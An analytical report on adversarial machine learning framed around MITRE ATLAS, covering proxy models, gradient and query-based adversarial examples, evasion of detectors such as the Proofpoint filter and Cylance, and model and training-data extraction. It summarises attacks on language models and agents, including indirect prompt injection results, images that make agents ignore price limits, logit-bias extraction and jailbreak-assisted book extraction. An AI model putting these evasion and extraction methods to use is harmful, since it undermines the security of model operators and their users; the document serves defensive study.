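- **Changing one word of the translation.** In a call for help about extreme heat, they replaced 100°F with 102°F, and Google translated the temperature as 22°C. Attacks of this kind worked on the copies for 77% to 88% of sentences. Of those successes, 22% carried over to Google, 12% to Bing and 23% to Systran.
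- **Turning nonsense into abuse.** They found garbled English that the services translated as threats or vulgar language. Between 11% and 17.5% of the successes on the copies carried over.
- **Spoiling any translation.** When they added the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to a sentence, Systran's output bore almost no resemblance to its normal translation. Its BLEU score against its own earlier output was 5, compared with about 60 after the addition of random word fragments.
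- **Hiding text.** They found a phrase that made Bing leave out the phrase itself and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences.

In the first two attacks, most of the errors found on a copy did not carry over to the original. An attacker can tolerate these failures because testing a candidate takes a single query. Even against Bing, about one in eight of the word changes worked.

### Copying an email filter

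In the Proofpoint case, the company's email filter wrote scores into message headers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how an outsider could get them. An attacker sends an email to a nonexistent address at a company that uses the filter. The filter scores the email, adds the scores to the header and passes it on to the company's mail server. The server can't find the recipient, so it returns the message to the sender with the scores still in it.

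Pearce and Landers, two researchers at Silent Break Security, used such scores to train a "copy-cat model" (*Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, 2019). The headers contained several scores, so they calculated how these correlated and chose one, "mlxlogscore", that seemed to reflect an email's overall safety, with higher values meaning safer. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in the email, ignoring their order.

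With the copy on their own computer, they could search for words that raised or lowered the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" made an email look safer, while "software", "99" and "unsub" made it look worse. They used these findings to write malicious emails that got good scores from the real filter. They presented the attack at DerbyCon in September 2019 in *42*, a talk about how red teams could use machine learning themselves.

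MITRE concludes that the emails bypassed the filter. Proofpoint disputes how much this achieved, pointing out that the copied engine detects only spam, not malware, and that "mlxlogscore" is an intermediate value that does not directly decide what the filter blocks. Most customers also use a second engine that updates continuously and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10.

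Proofpoint has an interest in a low rating, but its technical objections are plausible. A good intermediate score is weaker evidence of a bypass than a delivered email. However, the objections concern what an attacker could do with the copy, and Proofpoint accepts that all versions of the product were affected. It advised customers to reject emails to non-existent recipients before they reach the mail server. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint says would not make the filter less effective.

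### What makes a proxy good enough

A proxy can be less accurate than the target and still be useful to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues' two MetaMind proxies recognised 81% and 67% of ordinary test images, against the target's 95%. The second proxy was 14 percentage points less accurate than the first, but the attack's success rate was less than six points lower with it. In a test with traffic signs, a proxy with 60% accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71%.

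The researchers concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated, although the correlation across their nine proxy architectures is about 0.88. Much of that correlation comes from four proxies. Three had no convolutional layers and were both less accurate and less similar to the target, while the fourth had exactly the target's architecture and came out best on both measures. There is no clear relationship among the other five. This suggests that similarity to the target matters more than accuracy.

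A proxy can resemble its target by giving the same answers, including the same mistakes. To test how much this matters, Wallace and colleagues trained a translator on human translations from the same dataset that supplied their queries. Attacks calculated on this model transferred to Google's translator 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those calculated on the copy of Google's translator.

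Their proposed defence provides further evidence. They had their own translation model sometimes replace its best translation with another good one, chosen to steer any copy's training in the wrong direction. The more aggressively it did so, the less the copy's output matched the original's and the fewer attacks transferred.

| Defence | Match between copy and original (BLEU) | Attacks that transferred |
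|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 38% |
| Weak | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| Medium | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| Strong | 53.5 | 27% |

Transfer did not fall to zero, and it probably can't. Two models trained on separate halves of a dataset, neither imitating the other, still shared 11.5% of their weaknesses.

Besides agreeing with the target on labels, the proxy needs gradients that point in similar directions, because two models can give an image the same label and react differently when it changes. In the attack that Papernot and colleagues used on MetaMind, the sign of the gradient determines whether each pixel becomes lighter or darker. If the signs match everywhere, the proxy and the target lead to the same adversarial example. The team compared the signs for 10,000 images and found far more agreement than expected by chance, especially in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Agreement increased as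 training progressed, and proxies whose attacks transferred less well also agreed less with the target. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why transfer happens and leave a formal treatment to later work.

Finally, the target has to stay the same while the attacker collects its outputs. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and its second engine scored emails differently for each recipient. If an attacker averages the outputs of such a system over many recipients and weeks, the resulting proxy may not match any filter in use.

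### Proxies for current models

Most attackers cannot train a model comparable to the largest current ones, but they may not need to for attacks with images. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) compares seven attacks that alter a picture to change what a model reports seeing in it. All seven use proxies from CLIP, a family of public models that represent pictures and captions as comparable lists of numbers. The targets were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one part of the study. The researchers queried these models only after finishing the altered pictures. Success rates fell under stricter criteria for success, and some answers that matched the attacker's intended picture still contained details of the original.

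*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of pictures designed to make AI agents ignore price limits, gives an idea of how much the choice of proxy matters. Against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, pictures calculated on a single public model worked about 13% or 16% of the time, depending on which one was used. Pictures calculated to fool both public models at once worked about 41% of the time, and adding more proxies raised the rate only to about 45%. A weakness that two models share is apparently more likely to exist in a third.

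The attack is also more likely to succeed if the proxy and the target process pictures in a similar way. In a preliminary test in the same study, it succeeded on 82% of pictures when the target had a CLIP encoder (the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers), but on only 45% and 39% with two encoders from outside the CLIP family. An attacker usually doesn't know which encoder a commercial model has, so can't tell which success rate to expect.

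For text attacks, a vulnerable model seems to be a poor proxy for a robust one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which participants hid instructions in material that AI agents would read. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much more vulnerable model with public weights, none worked on Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

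These numbers are somewhat noisy, because attacks did not always succeed a second time even on the model they had originally fooled. But the difference is large, and it is inconvenient for attackers because the best stand-ins in this competition were robust commercial models, whose gradients outsiders cannot access.

### How well the staging tactic fits

Building a proxy fits the name AI Attack Staging better than the tactic's other techniques do, because the attacker is still preparing and hasn't yet made the target do anything wrong. MITRE's D3FEND entry for it, *Create Proxy AI Model*, lists no artifacts, like the entries for three of the access techniques. The entry may be unfinished, or a proxy trained on public data may leave no artifacts on the victim's side.

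Off-the-shelf proxies fit less well, because downloading CLIP requires neither knowledge of the target nor access to it. The same few CLIP models served as proxies for the products of three competing companies. Such a proxy resembles a general-purpose tool, and the attacker begins tailoring the attack only when choosing a picture and a victim.

Replication has a different problem, because the attacker needs access to the target to build the proxy and then uses the proxy as a substitute for better access. Silent Break's researchers started with scores from email headers and ended up with the parameters of a model that produced similar scores. In practice, this raised their level of access, but ATLAS records the step only as staging. MITRE is also inconsistent in how it classifies the next step, using the proxy to develop an attack. It classified this as white-box optimisation when its own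 red team calculated a pattern on a proxy of a face identification service, but as black-box transfer for the translators, the Proofpoint filter and Kaspersky's detector. Both are defensible, since the attacker has white-box access to the proxy and black-box access to the target.

There is a good argument against treating a proxy as a form of access. The attacks on the translators worked far more often on the copies than on the originals, which would not happen if the researchers had obtained the originals' parameters. Filing such a copy under Full AI Model Access would be misleading. But a case record should at least include how closely the proxy matched the target, since the success of the later steps depends on it.

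The division between the two tactics also matters to defenders because, in replication, they can observe only the queries, which ATLAS places under AI Model Access. An attacker who sends 800 queries from several accounts may look like several ordinary customers, but one who sends 4.5 million sentences is harder to overlook. Wallace and colleagues' defence must also act at this stage, by changing the answers before the attacker trains on them. This makes translations worse for honest users too. In one setting, the protected translator's BLEU score fell from 34.6 to 33.8, while the copy's fell from 34.5 to 32.7.

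## Crafting and testing adversarial inputs

An attacker who can query a model, or who has built a proxy of it, still has to find an input that causes the target to make an error. ATLAS covers searching for that input under Craft Adversarial Data and testing it under Verify Attack. Both techniques belong to AI Attack Staging, so they count as preparation, though that label fits some search methods much better than others.

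### The problem the attacker solves

A model's loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how far its output for an input x is from the correct label y. Developers train a model by adjusting the parameters θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes the input to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

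max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S

where δ is the change and S is the set of changes the attacker allows. In much of the work on images, S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a bound ε. Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of the change, or the number of pixels it touches. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class t, which makes the attack "targeted", minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) instead.

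The bound approximates the requirement that a person shouldn't notice the change, and it matters only where a person might look. MITRE points out that attackers don't always care whether anyone notices. Someone altering a malicious program can add as much as they like, provided that it still runs. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods developed for images often produce impossible inputs when applied to network traffic or program files, because features there depend on one another. Text has a related problem because words are discrete and, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

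### Following the gradient

With full access to a model, the attacker can calculate the gradient of the loss and move every feature in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Each feature moves by the full ε, up or down.

A linear classifier with three features might have the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and assigns class A if the total is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (1, 2, 0.2) scores 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.06, which is class A. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, so an attacker who may change each feature by at most 0.1 lowers the first and third features and raises the second, which gives (0.9, 2.1, 0.1). The new score is 0.45 − 0.63 + 0.08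 = −0.10, which is class B. The score has dropped by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.16. Any bound above 0.0375 would have been enough to change the class.

Random changes of the same size work less well. Of the eight ways to move each of the three features up or down by 0.1, two flip the class and one lands exactly on zero.

The difference grows with the number of features. If n weights have an average size of m, the aligned change shifts the score by εmn, because every feature's change moves the score in the same direction. Random changes mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal size they typically shift the score by about εm√n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers (three per pixel), so the aligned change shifts the score nearly 400 times as far as a typical random one. A change too small to see in any one pixel can therefore still change the label.

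Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier researchers had attributed the vulnerability to the models' irregularity. For a linear model such as logistic regression, the method finds the most damaging change within the bound. They tested a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and changes of 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered in the same way. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

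Neural networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original input becomes less reliable as the attacker moves away from it. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls back any feature that has changed by more than the bound allows. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and the bound is 0.03, the projection reduces a value of 0.54 to 0.53. The attacker then recalculates the gradient at the new point and takes the next step.

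This isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by restarting the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended in different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence is good for the networks they tested, though it doesn't rule out a rare, much higher peak.

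Developers can use the same procedure for defence. In adversarial training, they generate adversarial examples as the model trains and teach it to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and it classified only 46% of the photos correctly under their strongest attack. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the most promising defences but warn that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

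### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who only receives scores can estimate the gradient by nudging one feature at a time. If f(x) is the score and h is a small number, the attacker raises feature i by h, lowers it by h, and calculates

[f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a one in position i. In the example, with h = 0.01, nudging the first feature gives scores of 0.065 and 0.055. The difference, 0.01, divided by 0.02 is 0.5, which is the first weight. Six queries reveal all three weights.

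Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries per feature. A 224 × 224 colour image therefore needs 301,056 queries for a single gradient, and an attack with 100 steps would need about 30 million. Measuring each nudge against the score of the unaltered image only roughly halves the number. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of 536,406 queries for an image of 299 × 299 pixels.

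Their own attack avoids estimating the whole gradient by updating one pixel value or a small batch at a time, so each improvement takes only a few queries. It also searches over fewer variables than the image has pixels, refines the search in stages, and starts with the pixels that matter most. Later score-based attacks used other kinds of search, including random walks, instead of nudging single features.

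All of these methods need scores with enough decimal places. If the operator of the example classifier rounded its scores to one decimal place, 0.065 and 0.055 would both become 0.1, and the attacker would learn nothing from the nudge.

### Working from labels alone

When the attacker sees only labels, small nudges nearly always produce the same answer. The attacker can instead measure how far the input is from the boundary between two classes. For a direction d, define

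g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + r·d gets a different label

The attacker can estimate g(d) precisely by binary search, even though the service returns only a yes-or-no label. Each query tests the midpoint of an interval, and the label determines which half to keep. Ten queries narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. The attacker then searches for the direction with the smallest g(d).

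An attacker can fool the three-feature classifier without knowing its weights. The attacker starts by lowering all three features together, then reverses the direction of change for one feature at a time, keeping a reversal only if it brings the boundary closer.

| Direction tried | Distance to the boundary | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1) | 0.06 | Starts here |
| (+1, −1, −1) | None; the label never changes | Rejects the change |
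| (−1, +1, −1) | 0.0375 | Keeps the change |
| (−1, +1, +1) | None; the label never changes | Rejects the change |

The attacker ends up with (−1, +1, −1), the same direction that the fast gradient sign method calculates from the weights. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that attacks that flip signs this way approximate the sign of the true gradient.

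Reversing 150,528 numbers one at a time would be impractical, so an attack called RayS reverses half the image at once, then quarters, then eighths. This works because neighbouring pixels often have gradients with the same sign. A later attack, ADBA, runs fewer binary searches by trying two reversals at the current best distance and measuring further only if both change the label. Liu and colleagues use a better starting direction, which they derive from patterns in the original image without sending any queries. They also choose blocks that follow these patterns, because reversing a whole block gains little when its pixels need to move in opposite directions.

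Another family of methods estimates a direction of improvement from random samples. Boundary Attack, the first label-only method, moved randomly along the boundary and needed a large number of queries. Sign-OPT tries about 200 random variations of the current direction at each step. For each variation, the attacker needs only a query at the old distance to check whether the boundary is closer in that direction. The attacker then combines the results into one step.

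An attack can succeed without getting most of the gradient right. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work using model scores found that getting the signs right for the most important 20% to 30% of the gradient was enough to fool image classifiers more than 70% of the time.

Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need under 1,000 queries. Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on achieving more with few queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that predicts where the search is heading from its previous steps. It needed fewer queries than 13 earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photos. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests targeted attacks with query budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. Its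 method had the highest success rate of the six compared at every budget, including against models with adversarial training. The smallest budget is about a 600th of the number of queries needed for one naive gradient estimate, and GuidedRay works without scores. Each budget is a maximum, and an attack that runs out of queries has failed on that image.

Targeted attacks need more queries because the attacker has to reach one particular class, and most directions never lead to it. An attacker can derive a direction from another image by recording whether each pixel is brighter or darker in that image than in the original. Yuan and colleagues measured how often such directions work, comparing images of the target class with randomly chosen images of other classes.

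| Dataset | Number of classes | Directions from other classes that reached the target class | Directions from the target class that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

With 1,000 classes, using a single example of the target class makes a direction about 20 times as likely to work, but nine in ten such directions still fail. They fail because a direction made of signs shows which way each pixel should move but not how far. GuidedRay therefore generates many varied directions from images of the target class, tests each with one query, and starts the query-intensive search only when one of them works.

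### Attacks that transfer

To avoid relying on the peculiarities of one proxy, an attacker can calculate an adversarial example on several at once by maximising their average loss:

max (1/K) · [L(θ₁, x + δ, y) + … + L(θ_K, x + δ, y)]

where θ₁ to θ_K are the parameters of K proxies. A change that raises the loss of only one proxy contributes little to the average, so the search favours weaknesses that the proxies share. This is probably why a second proxy helped so much in the study of pictures that made AI agents ignore price limits.

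How often attacks transfer depends on both models and on which one was used to make the examples. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that identifies two main factors, the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the proxy model. The first factor fits these results, since the ordinary network was far more vulnerable.

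Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct attacks on the same model. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained misclassified 54% of photos under their strongest direct attack, and less than 36% under attacks built on other models. MITRE likewise describes white-box adversarial examples as the most effective against the target.

Targeted transfer is harder still. An untargeted example succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer, even one different from the proxy's, but a targeted example must lead both models to the same wrong class. Near a given photo, two models may agree fairly well on the boundary of the "dog" class but have quite different classes beyond it. With more classes, the two models are less likely to have the attacker's chosen class in the same place.

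Attackers can also combine a proxy with queries to the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients from proxies to find promising directions and labels from the target to correct them. This combination needed fewer queries than 11 other methods. Liu and colleagues object that such attacks get much worse when the proxy and the target have different architectures or handle different kinds of images. An attacker who knows nothing about the target therefore can't be sure of needing fewer queries.

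### Changing inputs by hand

The most successful attack on a commercial product in this part of ATLAS did not use gradients. Researchers at Skylight Cyber studied Cylance's antivirus software through its logs, public talks and patents, and noticed that it relied heavily on the text strings in a file and strongly favoured those found in a particular computer game. They appended some of these strings to malicious files. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 got past the detector, as did close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

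The added strings did not change what the programs did. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, pointed out that even unsophisticated attackers could use the method because they didn't have to rewrite anything. The same addition worked on nearly every file, so the research had to be done only once. Cylance began distributing a patch on 21 July 2019, but CERT/CC was unsure whether it would stop similar methods and advised customers to add other layers of detection.

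MITRE classifies this as Manual Modification, which describes the last step well. But the researchers' advantage came from the logs, which gave them much of the information a gradient would have about which features mattered and in which direction.

Criminals seem to prefer manual methods too. In the case of the altered company logos on phishing sites, researchers went through about 4,600 web pages that the detection system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, all apparently made with simple edits, according to Vassilev and colleagues. This is decent evidence that attackers use simple methods, but weaker evidence that they use nothing else. The sample included only uncertain pages, so it would have missed any optimised page that the system confidently accepted.

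### Patterns that have to survive a camera

A printed pattern may lose much of its effect before it reaches the model. In the three-feature example, a change of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.16, but if the camera records only a third of that change in poor light, the score falls by about 0.05 and stays positive. Turning the head can weaken the attack more, because it moves the pattern to different pixels, where the same change may even raise the score.

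The usual solution is called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for a change that works on average over many viewing conditions:

max E_T [L(θ, T(x + δ), y)]

T is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in distance or brightness, and E_T is the average over all such transformations. The attacker applies perhaps 30 random transformations to the current pattern, calculates the gradient for each, and updates the pattern using their average. If darkening a patch helps from the left but hurts from the right, the two gradients cancel and the attacker leaves the patch unchanged. The resulting pattern works from most angles, though usually less well from any one angle than a pattern made for that angle.

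MITRE records that its own red team used this method for the printed pattern that fooled a face identification service. Such patterns are often plainly visible, and the attacker limits where the change goes instead of how large it is. Vassilev and colleagues list printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and black and white stickers that fooled a road sign classifier. Systems that must first locate an object are harder to fool, because they examine many overlapping regions at different scales and the pattern has to work in all of them.

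Because of the averaging, an attacker who has no gradient and must rely on the target's answers also needs more queries for a physical attack, about 30 times as many with 30 transformations per step. It therefore makes sense that MITRE's red team worked on a proxy model.

### Testing the finished input

Verify Attack is most useful after a transfer attack, because the attacker can't otherwise know whether an example works on the target model. The word changes that Wallace and colleagues tried on Bing's translator worked 12% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tests 20 examples has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, assuming each succeeds or fails independently.

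Each query may cost the attacker money and leaves a log entry containing the finished adversarial input, the most revealing thing the attacker has. An owner who recognises the input can block it, add it to the training data with the correct label, and look up the account that sent it. A successful test makes recognition less likely, because a malicious file that a malware classifier accepts is logged as harmless. A failed test is riskier for the attacker, because the classifier flags the file and someone may investigate.

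An attacker with an offline copy of the model can test inputs without leaving a trace. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks did this with a public detector of the machine-generated web addresses that malware uses to contact its operators. The detector they downloaded recognised more than 70% of the addresses from each of 16 malware families. After they inserted one string into each address, the detection rate for every family fell below 25%. MITRE records this test as Verify Attack.

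MITRE also mentions attackers who verify an attack once and then use it on many devices that run copies of the same model, and attackers who test a pattern digitally before printing it. A successful digital test is weaker evidence that the attack will work, because it doesn't involve a camera.

### Watching for sequences of queries

A single test is hard to spot, but a query-based search leaves a long trail of nearly identical inputs. Someone measuring the distance to a decision boundary sends the same photo repeatedly with slightly different changes, which ordinary customers rarely do. In stateful detection, the operator records queries, compares each new one with earlier ones, and raises an alarm or refuses to answer when too many are close matches.

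The operator has to decide how similar queries must be before it treats them as an attack. Successive frames of a video are also nearly identical, so a strict threshold would lock out honest customers. The comparison should cover all accounts, because an attacker can spread the queries over many of them, for instance through services that resell access to AI models.

Adaptive attackers, who design their queries with the detector in mind, have weakened this kind of defence. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a well-known stateful detector, detected their attack 0% of the time. This result covers only one attack on one detector, and operators still have reason to keep query records. Detectors may still catch older attacks, which leave more queries to detect, and attackers have to do more work if they need to develop new methods. But an operator can't conclude from a lack of alerts that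 nobody is searching for adversarial inputs.

Stateful detection does not help against an adversarial example finished on a proxy model, which may arrive as a single query, or against someone testing software on their own computer.

### Where preparation ends

White-box and transfer attacks fit AI Attack Staging well. When the Microsoft red team crafted adversarial examples on a model it had stolen, the service's owner could have observed every later step but not the crafting itself.

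Even here, the test and the attack differed only in intention. The team sent the same inputs to the same API twice, first to check that they worked and then to achieve its goal. MITRE files the first time under AI Attack Staging and the second under Impact, though both would look the same in a defender's logs. An attacker who needs to get only one picture past a filter doesn't have to submit it again after a successful test, because the test has already achieved the goal.

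Attacks that search by querying the target fit the idea of preparation much less well, since every step of the crafting is also a live query. MITRE warns that the victim may be monitoring the API. Contact with the target doesn't by itself disqualify the crafting as preparation, because ATLAS also allows it in Reconnaissance, a preparatory tactic defined as gathering information "actively or passively".

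Label-only attacks differ from others in that the target already makes mistakes while the attacker prepares. Many of these methods start with an input that the model misclassifies, then reduce its difference from the original. In the three-feature example, the first binary search already produced misclassified inputs, and the remaining queries only found a closer point on the boundary. Whether the attacker is still preparing at that point depends on whether a person would notice the change, which the model's answers don't show. If nobody will look at the input, as with most malicious files, preparation ends with the first misclassified version.

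The sub-techniques reasonably separate methods by the attacker's access, but the hybrid attacks of 2025 fit more than one. Ma and colleagues' method is Black-Box Transfer when it queries the proxies and Black-Box Optimization when it queries the target, which it does several times per image. A defender would probably find it more useful to know whether the attacker crafted the input offline or on the live model, because that determines whether there is anything to detect before the attack.

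MITRE also scopes Craft Adversarial Data too narrowly, listing it as applying only to predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score inputs. Yet MITRE's own records list the technique for the attack on translation services, which produce text, and the altered pictures that fooled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came from the same kind of optimisation on proxies. Verify Attack applies to generative models and agents as well. A security team that filters the matrix for threats to a generative model would therefore find the technique for testing an adversarial picture but not the one for making it.

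## Extracting a model or its training data through queries

In some attacks, the attacker's goal is to get information from the model's answers. ATLAS covers these attacks in Exfiltration via AI Inference API, a technique under the Exfiltration tactic. It has three sub-techniques: Extract AI Model (copying the model), Infer Training Data Membership (finding out whether a record was in the training data) and Invert AI Model (reconstructing that data). Of the three, MITRE labels only Extract AI Model as "realized".

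### Solving for the parameters

A simple model's answers can reveal its parameters exactly. Logistic regression adds a constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum of the features and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b))

An attacker who receives p can undo the last step, because ln(p / (1 − p)) equals the total. Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with three weights and a bias has four unknowns, so four queries are enough. If the weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8 and the bias is 0.2, the attack goes as follows:

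| Input | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.5498 | 0.2 | b = 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.6682 | 0.7 | w₁ = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.4750 | −0.1 | w₂ = −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₃ = 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The four equations have to be independent. After the first two queries, sending the input (2, 0, 0) would waste money because the attacker could already predict the answer.

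Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They extracted two logistic regression models from Amazon's machine learning service, one with 650 queries and the other with 1,485, each in under three minutes. They also copied decision trees, which have no such equations, by changing one feature at a time to find where the answer changed.

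Rounding the probabilities gives only limited protection. With two decimal places, the four queries above still give weights of 0.51, −0.28 and 0.79. With one decimal place they give 0.85, 0 and 0.85, a poor copy that more queries would improve. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than training a copy on labels alone.

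If the API returns only labels, the attacker can use binary search to find inputs on the boundary between the classes, where the total is zero. Each of these inputs also gives an equation. But doubling every weight and the bias leaves all the labels unchanged, so the attacker can recover only the ratios between the parameters. These ratios are enough to reproduce every decision the classifier makes, but not its probabilities.

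### One layer of a production language model

A large language model has billions of parameters in many layers, and the equations are no longer linear. The last layer is an exception. It multiplies a list of h numbers from the layer before by a matrix W to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand.

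Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited this difference in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Because every list of logits comes from only h numbers, the lists can vary in only h independent ways. In a toy model with h = 2 and five tokens, any third list of logits is a weighted sum of the first two, unless those two are multiples of each other. An attacker can therefore collect lists for different prompts until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is h. The same lists reveal W, up to an unknown change of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's output.

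The APIs returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they also let customers add a bias to any token's logit, a feature meant for encouraging or discouraging particular words. The researchers added a large bias to a few tokens so that the API would return them, compared their log-probabilities with that of a reference token, and subtracted the bias. At four new tokens per query, a full list of logits for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries.

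The researchers recovered the whole matrix of two OpenAI models for under $20, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also recovered h for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000. In response, OpenAI and Google added defences to their APIs similar to those the paper proposes. The simplest defence is to stop customers from combining a bias with log-probabilities in one request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

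A model's last layer is of little use without the others. But the attack showed that an API could leak precise facts about a model whose size its owner had kept secret, and that two harmless-looking features could together cause the leak.

### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis. An attacker can often do this because models tend to make more confident predictions on records from their training data than on new ones.

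Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, turned this tendency into an attack:

1. Collect or generate data that resembles the target's training data.
2. Train several "shadow models" for the same task, each on a known part of that data.
3. Query each shadow model with records it was trained on and records it wasn't, and label its answers "in" or "out".
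4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. Query the target with the record in question and give its answer to the classifier.

They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 records of shopping habits. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google and 74% against Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing. It still reached about 90% against Google when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic records.

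The attack is much weaker against language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, often with only one or a few passes over each document, so a single document leaves little trace. Attackers also can't afford to train many shadow models as large as the target. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did train many shadow models, and they used one of the strongest known methods to attack models of up to a billion parameters.

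The attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training document above a random document that was not in the training data, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For many individual documents, the attack's classification depended so much on randomness in training that it was no better than a coin flip. Such results could support a claim about a large collection of documents, but could hardly support one about a single person's file. The models were also far smaller than current commercial ones.

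### Reconstructing training data

In model inversion, the attacker starts without a data record. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack that reconstructed faces from a face recognition model using only a person's name and the model's scores. The attack changed the pixels of an image step by step to raise the score for that name. Targeted adversarial examples are produced by the same kind of search, except that in model inversion the attacker doesn't start from a real photo or have to stay close to one. Skilled crowd workers could use the reconstructed image to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

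The resulting image scores highly for the name but need not match any one training photo. It revealed something private because each class contained a single person. The same search on the class "dog", which covers many dogs, would not produce an image of any particular dog.

Language models can leak their training data more directly, by reproducing passages word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. Eventually it stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of which matched web pages exactly. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data.

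In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four models. They gave each model the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak but then produced 95.8% of one book. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and refused to continue after about 4%. All four models now have successors.

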